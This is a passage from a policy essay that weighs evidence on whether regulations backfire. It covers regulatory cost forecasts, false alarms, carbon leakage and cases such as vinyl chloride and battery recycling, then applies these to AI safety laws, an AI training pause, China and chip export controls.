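Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reported 34 new comparisons of forecasts with outcomes and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, 10 of the 22 benefit forecasts among them were at least 25 percent too high, and six were too low. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and could not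 determine whether the agency generally overestimates or underestimates costs. They did find that for nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies had complied in substantially different ways from those EPA expected.

Campaigners on both sides are more confident than this. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2015), a Canadian group, says that forecasts are usually at least double the actual cost of environmental rules and often ten times as high. AGC, the American builders' trade association, says in *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012) that EPA consistently underestimates costs. The systematic reviews support neither claim. They suggest that a rule will probably cost somewhat less in total, and achieve somewhat less, than its regulator forecast.

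All these counts test regulators' forecasts, but predictions of ruin usually come from industry. In a 1980 study described in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts from both. They found that EPA's forecasts of spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Because the study used totals for whole industries, it is hard to tell how much of the spending any particular rule caused.

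### Why the forecasts miss

Once companies have to comply with a rule, they look for cheap ways to do it, and these are hard to predict. Legal requirements also push cost estimates up. An agency that wants its rule to survive in court often has to name an existing technology that can meet the limit, and it bases its cost estimate on that technology. Companies can use anything cheaper, so the estimate is closer to a maximum than to a best guess. In one case described by Harrington and colleagues, officials expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

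Innovation takes time, however, and an industry may gain that time by protesting. If opponents delay a rule for several years and then comply cheaply, their original estimate may have been about right, even if it looks like scaremongering, because the rule they objected to would have taken effect at once.

Other errors come from misjudging what would have happened without the rule. OSHA, for example, overestimated how many textile workers its cotton dust rule would affect, so it overestimated both the rule's cost and its benefit. Incomplete compliance also makes both smaller than predicted. Spending on OSHA's rule for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, was far below the forecast, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply.

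Incentives also push cost estimates up. Agencies get much of their data from the companies they are about to regulate, which have a reason to exaggerate and little reason to pay to find the cheapest way to comply before the rule is final. Companies will complain if an estimate is too low, and the agency may correct it, but hardly anyone complains if it is too high. Agencies also tend to soften rules at the last minute without updating their estimates. Some economists have suspected regulators of understating costs to get their rules through, but Harrington and colleagues found no support for this at EPA or OSHA. As the Office of Management and Budget pointed out, the evidence on benefits better fits the suspicion that regulators skew estimates in favor of their rules.

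Underestimates of cost are more common when the government itself builds something. Ecologic's *Literature survey ex-post costs*, part of a review for the European Commission, found few European rules that had cost companies more than forecast, but reported anecdotal evidence that public projects such as sewage works tend to cost more than estimated. Regulators also underestimate costs when they count on a technology that doesn't arrive. The EPA expected its 2010 requirement to blend renewable fuel into petrol to save money, partly because it forecast that petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022. The two prices stayed close, and the cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste that the plan relied on never reached commercial scale.

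A rule can also cost more and achieve less than predicted and still be worth having. The high-mounted brake light that American regulators required on cars cost twice the forecast and delivered an eighth of the expected benefit, but the Office of Management and Budget still considered it very cost-effective.

Regulators can deal with this uncertainty by writing rules that adjust to actual costs. Farber, in *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs*, notes that many rules contain an escape hatch in case costs turn out much higher than expected, and suggests adding a ratchet that tightens the rule automatically if costs turn out unexpectedly low.

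None of these studies tests the most common economic objection to AI regulation, that it will slow innovation. Agencies in this period did not include discouraged investment or lost innovation in their estimates for individual rules, so there are no forecasts to compare with outcomes. People can fairly cite vinyl chloride or cotton dust to argue that fears about the price of AI audits and testing are exaggerated, but not to dismiss the fear that companies will never develop some products.

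### Alleged false alarms

Some critics say that regulators waste effort on dangers that turn out to be trivial or imaginary. Kaivanto (2025), writing about AI policy, describes such mistakes in statistical terms. Blocking a harmless innovation is a type I error, or false positive, and permitting a harmful one is a type II error. He argues that moderate versions of the precautionary principle and its rival, the innovation principle, don't contradict each other, because each requires policymakers to consider the harm from both kinds of error.

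Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to find out how common regulatory false positives are. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. They sorted these by whether the risk had turned out to be real, whether the science was still unsettled, whether the alarm had led to any regulation, and whether the complaint was really about a trade-off between two risks. They judged only four to be genuine false positives. In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner listed the four as the American response to swine flu in 1976, restrictions on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a maize blight in the southern United States.

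Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt but thought the sorting was biased towards finding real risks. He argued that the review sometimes classified a risk as real because nobody had identified a safe level of exposure, or because an observational study had found an association, without showing that the substance had caused any harm. He also thought it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such criteria, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms.

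This objection is serious, so four is better read as a minimum. Even a perfect classification wouldn't give the share of precautionary rules that were unnecessary, because critics had picked out the 88 cases and the review did not compare them with all the rules that nobody complained about. The review does show that lists of notorious false alarms are unreliable, since many of the entries are disputed or never led to regulation.

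The American swine flu vaccination campaign clearly backfired. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped when doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. But officials could not have known beforehand that the virus would not spread, so the result doesn't prove that their decision was unreasonable.

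### Three cases in which the feared ruin did not come

Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC plastic. In 1974, after doctors had linked it to a rare liver cancer in exposed workers, OSHA cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 1. The industry said the new limit was impossible to meet and would threaten most of the plants, and OSHA's own technical consultant also doubted that it was feasible. OSHA went ahead, and the companies complied fully within 18 months, spending about a quarter of the $1 billion the consultant had estimated. Within a year of the rule, a "stripping" process that OSHA had not foreseen was on the market, and it both reduced workers' exposure and improved production. Costs rose and the industry lost some capacity, as its representatives had said, but the Office of Technology Assessment found both effects modest.

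The American limits on sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, are the most often cited example of exaggerated costs. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 capped emissions from power stations and let their owners trade permits, each allowing one ton. Early industry estimates put the cost of removing a ton as high as $1,500, but permits sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 soon afterwards. This looks like an exaggeration of at least tenfold.

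A permit price, however, reflects the cost of removing one more ton at a given moment, which can be far below the average cost per ton. The total cost was much closer to what the government had expected. According to Fraas and colleagues, EPA had forecast $700 million to $1.5 billion a year, and later studies put the actual cost in 1995 and 1996 at about $700 million to $900 million. Some owners had already bought expensive equipment to clean their exhaust gases, and others had cut emissions early to save permits for later.

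Several things made cutting emissions cheaper than expected. The cleaning equipment removed about 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide instead of the 80 to 85 percent forecasters had assumed. Engineers found that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, while the forecasts had allowed for 5 percent. Railway deregulation also made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the West. Harrington and colleagues report that this and other outside changes would have removed about two million tons of emissions even without the law, so part of the apparent success was due to railway policy.

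The third case is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents. As late as 1990, an American trade group, the Air-Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute, warned Congress of shutdowns in supermarkets, office buildings and hospitals. The shutdowns did not happen. The United States achieved a 40 percent cut in CFCs by 1990 and a 70 percent cut by 1993. EPA had analysed making those cuts by 1994 and 1998.

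The official cost estimates erred in both directions. A 1986 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, overestimated the cost overall. Nobody could yet produce HFC-134a commercially, so the study could not account for the chemical's use in most new American car air conditioners soon afterward. EPA's 1988 estimate was somewhat too low, partly because governments later agreed to move faster. The chemical company du Pont held patents on several substitutes and may have seen the treaty as a chance to gain market share, but that motive would not be an argument against the treaty.

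The new chemicals, HFCs, do not destroy ozone, but they are greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a causes roughly 1,400 times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The figure for CFC-12, the chemical it replaced, is roughly 10,000. Compared with continued use of CFCs, the treaty greatly reduced warming. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that it had already done far more for the climate than the first round of targets under the Kyoto Protocol would. HFC use kept growing as more people bought air conditioners, and in 2016 governments dealt with this side effect by amending the treaty at Kigali to phase down HFCs as well, without bringing back CFCs.

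In each of these cases, companies could keep selling plastic, electricity or refrigerators while changing how they made them. A rule that requires AI developers to test their models or secure their computers leaves similar room to find new methods. A pause on training leaves much less because it prohibits the activity itself, so these cases are weaker evidence that a pause would do less harm than its critics expect.

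### Two policies that did measurable harm

"Ban the box" laws forbid employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Their supporters wanted to help people with convictions get past the first stage of hiring. Many also hoped to reduce racial inequality, because black men in the United States are much more likely to have a record.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the effect in a study published in 2018. They sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect there. The applicants were young men, randomly given a conviction or none and a name that suggested they were black or white. Employers who asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back an applicant without one, so the laws addressed a real problem. But among employers who had to stop asking, the advantage of white applicants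 over similar black applicants grew from 7 percent to 43 percent, apparently because some employers guessed from race who had a record.

Later studies disagree about how much this affected actual employment. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen reported in 2020 that the laws had reduced employment among young black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. In 2024 Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in how that study had recorded the laws, and found a similar effect in one national survey but no detectable effect in a second, much larger one. Evan Rose found that a 2013 Seattle law made almost no difference to the jobs and earnings of people with convictions.

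The evidence is therefore strong for callbacks but weak for overall employment. Whether the policy was perverse depends on its aim. If the aim was to reduce racial inequality in hiring, Agan and Starr found that it had the opposite effect. If the aim was to help people with criminal records find work, Rose's result suggests it was futile, at least in Seattle.

Economists saw the danger in advance. In 2006 Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll found that employers who checked criminal records were more likely to hire black men, particularly if those employers were reluctant to hire anyone with a conviction. This implied that hiding the records might hurt black applicants without a criminal record. Most of the states and cities that banned the box did so after the study appeared.

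Germany's nuclear phase-out did harm on a larger scale. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power stations to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal-fired power and imports had replaced most of the lost output. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from some 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths.

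The phase-out was meant to protect people from nuclear accidents and waste, so the offset ratio should compare deaths caused with deaths prevented. To offset the 1,100 pollution deaths a year that the working paper estimated, the closures would have had to prevent an accident killing 10,000 people, about as many as some estimates give for Chernobyl, every nine years. Even if pollution killed only a quarter as many people, the closures would have had to prevent such an accident every 36 years. Few people think German reactors were that dangerous, which puts r well above 1. A defender of the policy could point to other harms, such as the loss of land around a damaged reactor, or argue that wind and solar power would have grown more slowly if the reactors had stayed open. The second argument is stronger, but the additional wind and solar power would have to have replaced a great deal of coal.

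This harm was also predictable. Energy analysts said in 2011 that fossil fuels would fill much of the gap. They worried mostly about carbon dioxide, but local pollution did more of the measured harm.

In both cases the critics could name the substitute people would use for what the policy removed. Employers who could not see applicants' criminal records would use race, and grid operators who lost nuclear power would use coal. Researchers could check either claim before the policy took effect by looking at how employers already behaved or which power stations had spare capacity. The plastics industry predicted ruin because of what its engineers did not yet know how to do, and they learned to do it within a year.

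### Why there is no overall rate of backfiring

The evidence doesn't show what share of regulations backfire, though that share could be a useful starting point for judging a new one. Researchers study rules they can get data on, and writers choose examples that make a point. Backfiring would look normal in a list of opioid reformulation, endangered species protection and European privacy law, and rare in a list of vinyl chloride, sulphur dioxide and the rules on recombinant DNA. The Office of Management and Budget called its own set of 47 rules a convenience sample, and it covered fewer than a tenth of the major rules issued in the period.

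The cost studies don't help estimate r, because r leaves out expense. The vinyl chloride rule would still have prevented liver cancer if it had cost $10 billion. The closest thing to a relevant count comes from the Office of Management and Budget's table, which includes three workplace safety rules, on electric power generation, logging and scaffolding, that later analysis found had produced no benefits. Three of the 47 rules were therefore apparently futile, but the number that were perverse is unknown.

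The record also leaves out bills that legislators dropped after hearing objections. Agencies change some rules before issuing them, too. Richard Morgenstern and Marc Landy studied how agencies developed twelve rules and found that the agencies made changes that reduced the cost of every one. Objections to the earlier drafts may have been correct, and may be why the final rules did less damage than opponents had predicted.

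## Whether restricted work moves to other places

People often warn that an AI safety law will push developers to places with weaker rules and leave the world less safe than before. This warning is about displacement, the movement of restricted activity to another place or developer, which economists also call leakage. Whether the warning is right depends on two quantities.

Suppose a restriction stops work that carries 100 units of danger. If a share L of that work reappears elsewhere and is k times as dangerous there, the restriction adds 100 × L × k units. It therefore increases total danger only when L × k, the offset ratio, exceeds 1. Take k = 3. If L = 0.2, the restriction removes 100 units and adds 60, so danger falls by 40 percent. If L = 0.6, it adds 180 units, and danger rises by 80 percent. The break-even point is a third of the work moving.

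L includes only work that happens elsewhere because of the restriction. If a foreign laboratory would have trained the same model anyway, that model isn't part of L, however dangerous it is. L can exceed 1 if rivals respond by doing more work than the restriction stopped. It can be negative if outsiders slow down too, because they depend on the restricted companies for ideas or for models to copy.

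Many rules let work continue but make people do it more safely, and such a rule can backfire even if much less of the work moves. Suppose a rule makes the work that stays 30 percent safer, and the alternative location is three times as dangerous as the original was before the rule. If a tenth of the work leaves, total danger is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.93 of its old level. If a fifth leaves, it is 1.16. The rule backfires once more than about 13 percent of the work leaves. But if the alternative location is only as dangerous as the original was before the rule, the rule doesn't backfire however much work leaves, because that work is no more dangerous than before and the rest is safer.

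For AI, L depends on how much of the world's frontier training the rule covers, whether anyone outside it has spare chips, electricity and engineers, and whether chipmakers are allowed to sell outsiders the chips that restricted companies stop buying. Analysts can estimate most of this from chip sales, power contracts and hiring. The value of k depends on how well the other developers test their models, whether they can keep thieves from copying them, whether they publish them for anyone to download, and whether their government could step in if something went wrong. These facts are much harder to observe from outside, and people who make the displacement argument rarely offer a figure for k.

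### Factories that moved and factories that stayed

The largest body of evidence on displacement concerns carbon prices. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so k is 1 and a carbon price backfires only if L is above 1. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pooled 25 studies that used economic models to predict leakage from schemes in which companies trade emission permits. The predictions ranged from −8.25 percent to 90 percent, with a mean of about 27 percent. A scheme would therefore keep a tenth of its benefit at the highest predicted leakage and nearly three quarters at the mean.

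In these models, leakage depends heavily on which countries take part. Chen and colleagues found that covering another 10 percent of the world's emissions lowered predicted leakage by nearly five percentage points. They cite one model in which leakage from lost competitiveness drops from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joins Europe's efforts. Taxes on imports from unregulated countries, or subsidies for domestic output, lowered predicted leakage by about nine points. Leakage also occurs through fuel prices. When regulated countries burn less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more, so including fuel exporters in the coalition helps. A pause on AI training could similarly make chips cheaper for whoever was still training, unless the countries that export chips were part of the agreement.

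Models can be wrong, and it is less clear what companies actually did. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, 261 of which fell under the European Union's carbon market. It found no evidence of leakage, even though leakage should appear first in multinationals, which already have plants in several regions and can easily shift production between them. However, permits were cheap for much of that period and exposed industries got many of them free, so companies had little reason to move production. A later VoxEU column reported that leakage did occur in regulated industries and was not as negligible as earlier work had suggested.

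Part of the explanation may be that companies seldom abandon a working steel mill but can easily build the next one elsewhere. The studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed found mixed evidence for trade in goods and for transfers within companies, but they found signs of investment relocating, both from Europe and from the Chinese regions that tried out carbon markets. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, accordingly look at where companies put new capacity as carbon prices change. For AI, too, the location of new data centres is probably a better early sign of displacement than where companies have their headquarters.

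Much of the work in battery recycling did move. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, found that lead levels fell by 44 percent near the American plants where the new limit made a difference. Exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled by the end of 2014. Between 2008 and 2013 the value added by Mexican battery recyclers grew by 243 percent, while it shrank slightly in comparable industries. Within two miles of the Mexican plants, the share of babies with low birth weight rose by two percentage points, from 9.5 percent, compared with areas slightly farther away. Nearly all of the harm fell on babies born in hospitals that serve poorer mothers.

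This is an ugly case of what Graham and Wiener call a risk transfer. Whether it also increased total harm depends on how the damage in Mexico compares with the benefit to Americans living near the cleaner plants. Before 2009 both countries had the same legal limit, so k was nominally 1, but weaker enforcement or more crowded neighbourhoods could have made the true value higher.

Tanaka and colleagues present the case as an exception to research that has found little movement of dirty industry from rich countries to poor ones. Displacement was unusually easy because Mexico already had recyclers, old batteries are cheap to ship, and the United States had an agreement that allowed the trade. Meeting the new limit would have cost 14 American plants a total of about $9.6 million a year, or roughly $700,000 each, which was apparently enough to send batteries over the border.

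### Three restrictions on technology

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Scientists had called a voluntary moratorium on some of this work two years earlier, but Harvard's plan for a new laboratory alarmed the mayor. The council asked a panel of residents to study the question. Federal safety guidelines already covered the research, but they bound only scientists with federal money. In February 1977 the council followed the panel's advice and let the research resume under an ordinance that applied those guidelines, with some additions, to everyone in the city.

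Some work did move elsewhere. The biologist Tom Maniatis moved from Harvard to the California Institute of Technology, partly because of the dispute, and came back a few years later. In 1978 a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert went to Porton Down, a British military research site, to try to clone the human insulin gene, because federal rules required a level of containment that Harvard didn't have. The move made the work safer, so k was below 1 in that case.

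Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Biogen, which Gilbert helped to found, set up there in the early 1980s, and many others followed. Admirers of the ordinance argue that its settled rules attracted companies because a neighbouring town might have imposed a sudden ban. The presence of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a simpler explanation. The ordinance didn't drive the industry away, but it put little burden on companies once the council lifted the moratorium, which lasted only seven months.

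American satellite makers fared worse. In 1998 investigators were examining whether two of them had given China technical help that could improve its missiles, and Congress responded by putting commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons from March 1999. Foreign customers then faced slow and unpredictable licensing, even for sales unrelated to China. A European manufacturer began offering satellites without controlled American parts, and could therefore sell them to Chinese customers and launch them on Chinese rockets. Estimates of the American market share vary with what they count, but most show a fall from more than 60 percent in the late 1990s to about half or less by the mid-2000s.

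The rules were not the only cause. Demand for satellites collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended, and European governments had been supporting their own manufacturers for years. The case is still good evidence for a jeopardy objection, because the rules put an American industry at a disadvantage against competitors who could already make a similar product. There is weaker evidence that the rules defeated their own aim. China got to launch European satellites, but it did not get the American know-how that Congress wanted to protect. In 2013 Congress let the government ease the rules for most commercial satellites but kept the ban on sales to China, and it could have done this from the start.

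The Biological Weapons Convention is the most troubling precedent for an international agreement on AI, because the Soviet Union secretly violated it despite being one of its official sponsors. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty banning them took effect in 1975. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union set up a secret programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

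Not all of this was displacement. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades before the treaty, and some Soviet officials apparently thought the Americans were lying about having stopped. A continued American programme would hardly have made them do less. So L may have been small, and the treaty's failure in the Soviet case was mostly futility. But secrecy probably increased k, since doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat victims without knowing what had happened. The treaty did not provide for inspections, which is why people who negotiate about AI emphasise verification so much.

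### Developers and state laws

California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Eight California Democrats in Congress warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release their models in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026; *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, 2026).

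| Law | Status | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, liability for serious harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
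| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no leading developer appears to have left California because of it. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas, but he blamed a law about schools and gender identity. A few weeks later, he endorsed SB 1047.

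This doesn't prove that Kwon was wrong about SB 1047. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and most of the liability, the parts developers had most reason to avoid. The AI boom could also hide some displacement, since a company may be growing in San Francisco while hiring elsewhere for a team it would otherwise have put there. The Illinois audits will be a better test of one of the disputed requirements once they begin in 2028.

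A more basic problem with the prediction, as Wiener pointed out at the time, is that SB 1047 would have covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. A company that moved to Texas would have paid to relocate and still had the same obligations. To escape them, it would have had to stop serving customers in California, the largest state economy in the country. Companies do sometimes withhold products in this way, as Meta did in 2024 when it declined to release some of its models in the European Union, citing uncertainty about regulation. But as more large states pass similar laws, withdrawing from all of them costs more.

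Even if developers moved to another state, safety would not suffer much. The same company with the same staff would be about as careful in Austin as it had been in San Francisco before the law, so k would be close to 1 and the law would not backfire. California would lose jobs and tax revenue, which is a jeopardy objection and a fair concern for a governor, but it is no reason to think the law would make AI more dangerous.

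### A pause and China

Most American developers could not realistically move to China, so the argument about China is about who would do the work instead. On 15 September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", which he said would have serious consequences for national security. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he added that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with his main point. If a slowdown makes America lose its lead, it does so whether Congress orders it or the companies choose it.

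Dario Amodei of Anthropic largely agrees with Johnson about a pause by the United States alone. He wrote in a post on 6 December that the American industry should not pause unilaterally, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thinks such a pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety. He called the chances of it happening "very low", and thought the chances of it lasting long were lower still, but said "we should try".

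Johnson's objection therefore applies to a unilateral pause but not to the kind Amodei would accept. If every country with the means to train frontier models stopped, and could check that the others had, the work would have nowhere to go and L would be close to zero. The Soviet programme shows that this depends heavily on whether countries can check each other.

China's responses so far give little reason to expect such an agreement soon. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes a South China Morning Post report on a 2 December forum in Hong Kong, where several of the country's senior AI figures discussed the American calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that restrictions should apply only to systems that could exceed their design limits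 or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, was more worried and warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it.

They spoke four days before Amodei's post, so none of them was responding to his offer of a joint pause. The Chinese foreign ministry responded on 8 December, when its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework to keep AI under control, according to The News International. She made no commitments on China's behalf, but her response was friendlier than Beijing's in September. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Amodei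 had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment for making them. That request probably made it harder to persuade China to join a pause.

In June 2026 Chinese developers were about "100 days behind" the Americans in frontier models, according to an estimate quoted in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026). If that is right and Chinese progress continued at the same speed, America would still be ahead after pausing alone for six weeks, but almost nine months behind after pausing alone for a year. Johnson's worry is therefore plausible for a long pause and much weaker for a short one.

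Losing the lead would not by itself make AI more dangerous. Chinese companies are already working as fast as their chips allow, and they would have done most of their work during an American pause anyway, so that work doesn't count towards L. A pause would add to L only if it gave Chinese developers something they lack now, such as chips that American companies no longer needed, or investors and engineers who wanted to be where frontier AI was still advancing. It could even slow Chinese developers down, to the extent that they learn from American models. L for an American pause is therefore probably well below 1. The pause would raise the danger only if k were large enough to make up for that, and there isn't much evidence about k. Gong himself proposes that the two countries agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents developers must report, which would help to provide some.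 After their September summit, Washington and Beijing announced a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents, but according to Kanchwala its current status is unclear.

Someone can still oppose a pause because Chinese leadership in AI would be bad even if Chinese models were perfectly safe. Many Americans believe this, for reasons of military power and political freedom. This is a jeopardy objection, and Johnson didn't say how much danger a pause would have to remove to justify a given loss of America's lead.

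Amodei thinks a general slowdown is more realistic than a pause. In his plan, democracies would regulate their own developers and restrict what China can buy, and China would hold back because AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists chip export controls and limits on copying models among the measures he favours. These resemble the anti-leakage measures used with carbon pricing, and they make sense alongside domestic rules. The weakest part of the plan is its reliance on China to restrain itself. Gao's comments suggest that some Chinese officials might accept limits on systems that rewrite their own goals, but nothing the panel said suggests that China wants to slow down overall.

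### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Critics say this has given Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 percent to 50 percent. Huang has an interest in the matter because Nvidia lost sales under the controls, but the mechanism he describes is real and also hurt American satellite makers.

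The controls would backfire if they led China's own factories to add more computing power than the controls keep out. Suppose the controls deny China 100 units of computing power a year, and the Chinese industry they stimulate adds 20 units in the first year, 40 in the second, and so on. The two amounts are equal in the fifth year, and from the sixth China gets more computing power each year than it would have had without the controls. China recovers its total loss by the end of the ninth year. A policy like this can succeed for several years and then do harm, so someone who expects the most important AI developments within five years should favor it much more than someone who expects them in twenty.

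Any estimate of how much the export controls have spurred Chinese progress should exclude progress that would have happened anyway. Beijing created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and was already trying to end its dependence on foreign chips. The controls have probably made that effort more urgent, and Chinese companies have since found ways around some of them. In 2023, for example, Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many American officials had thought possible. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry is working around its lack of computing power by changing both hardware and models.

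The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Chinese executives at a Beijing conference in January 2026 still named limited computing capacity and American export controls as major hurdles, and put American computing infrastructure at 10 to 100 times the size of China's. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic about a Chinese company taking the lead, but he also cited the shortage of advanced chipmaking tools, according to GDN Online. One analyst quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suspected the executives of lobbying Beijing to let them buy more Nvidia chips. But companies with a good domestic substitute would have little reason to lobby for Nvidia's.

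European companies could already build a competitive satellite in 1999, but in 2022 no Chinese company could make chips to match Nvidia's best, and the chip controls also cover the tools that would help one do so. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important tools, adopted their own restrictions in 2023. As with carbon, a restriction leaks less when the main alternative suppliers join it. It leaks more when the US government relaxes it, as in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers.

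Developers can also make up for missing chips by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). How much distillation helps is uncertain. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official as saying the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

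If the official is right, the small gap between Chinese and American models shows that export controls left distillation open as another route, and isn't evidence that the controls have strengthened China's chip industry. Chinese developers that rely on distillation also depend on American progress, because they can't copy a model that nobody has trained yet. That weakens the claim that China would race ahead during an American pause. The limits on distillation that Amodei wants would set Chinese companies back now but also push them to learn to manage without American models.

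Critics of the controls would have a much stronger case if Chinese factories began making enough good AI chips to replace the imports China has lost. Evidence on this would come from the factories' output, the share of usable chips they get from each silicon wafer, and whether Chinese developers still want Nvidia's products when both governments let them buy. Model rankings can't show whether Chinese chips have replaced the lost imports.

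## Whether a pause leads to faster and riskier progress later

Even if nobody else takes up the work, a pause could do harm when it ends. While training is paused, chips get cheaper and researchers find better methods, so developers build up capacity they aren't allowed to use. This unused capacity is called an overhang. If developers can suddenly use all of it, AI may advance much faster than it would have without a pause, and critics fear that the burst would be more dangerous than steady progress.

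Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. She expected governments to pause the training of new models but not the development of chips, because video games, science and many businesses use the same chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. If the pause ended all at once, developers could put the whole improvement into their next models. Belrose feared that they would have no time to find the faults in one generation of models before building the next. She thought sudden jumps like this accounted for almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

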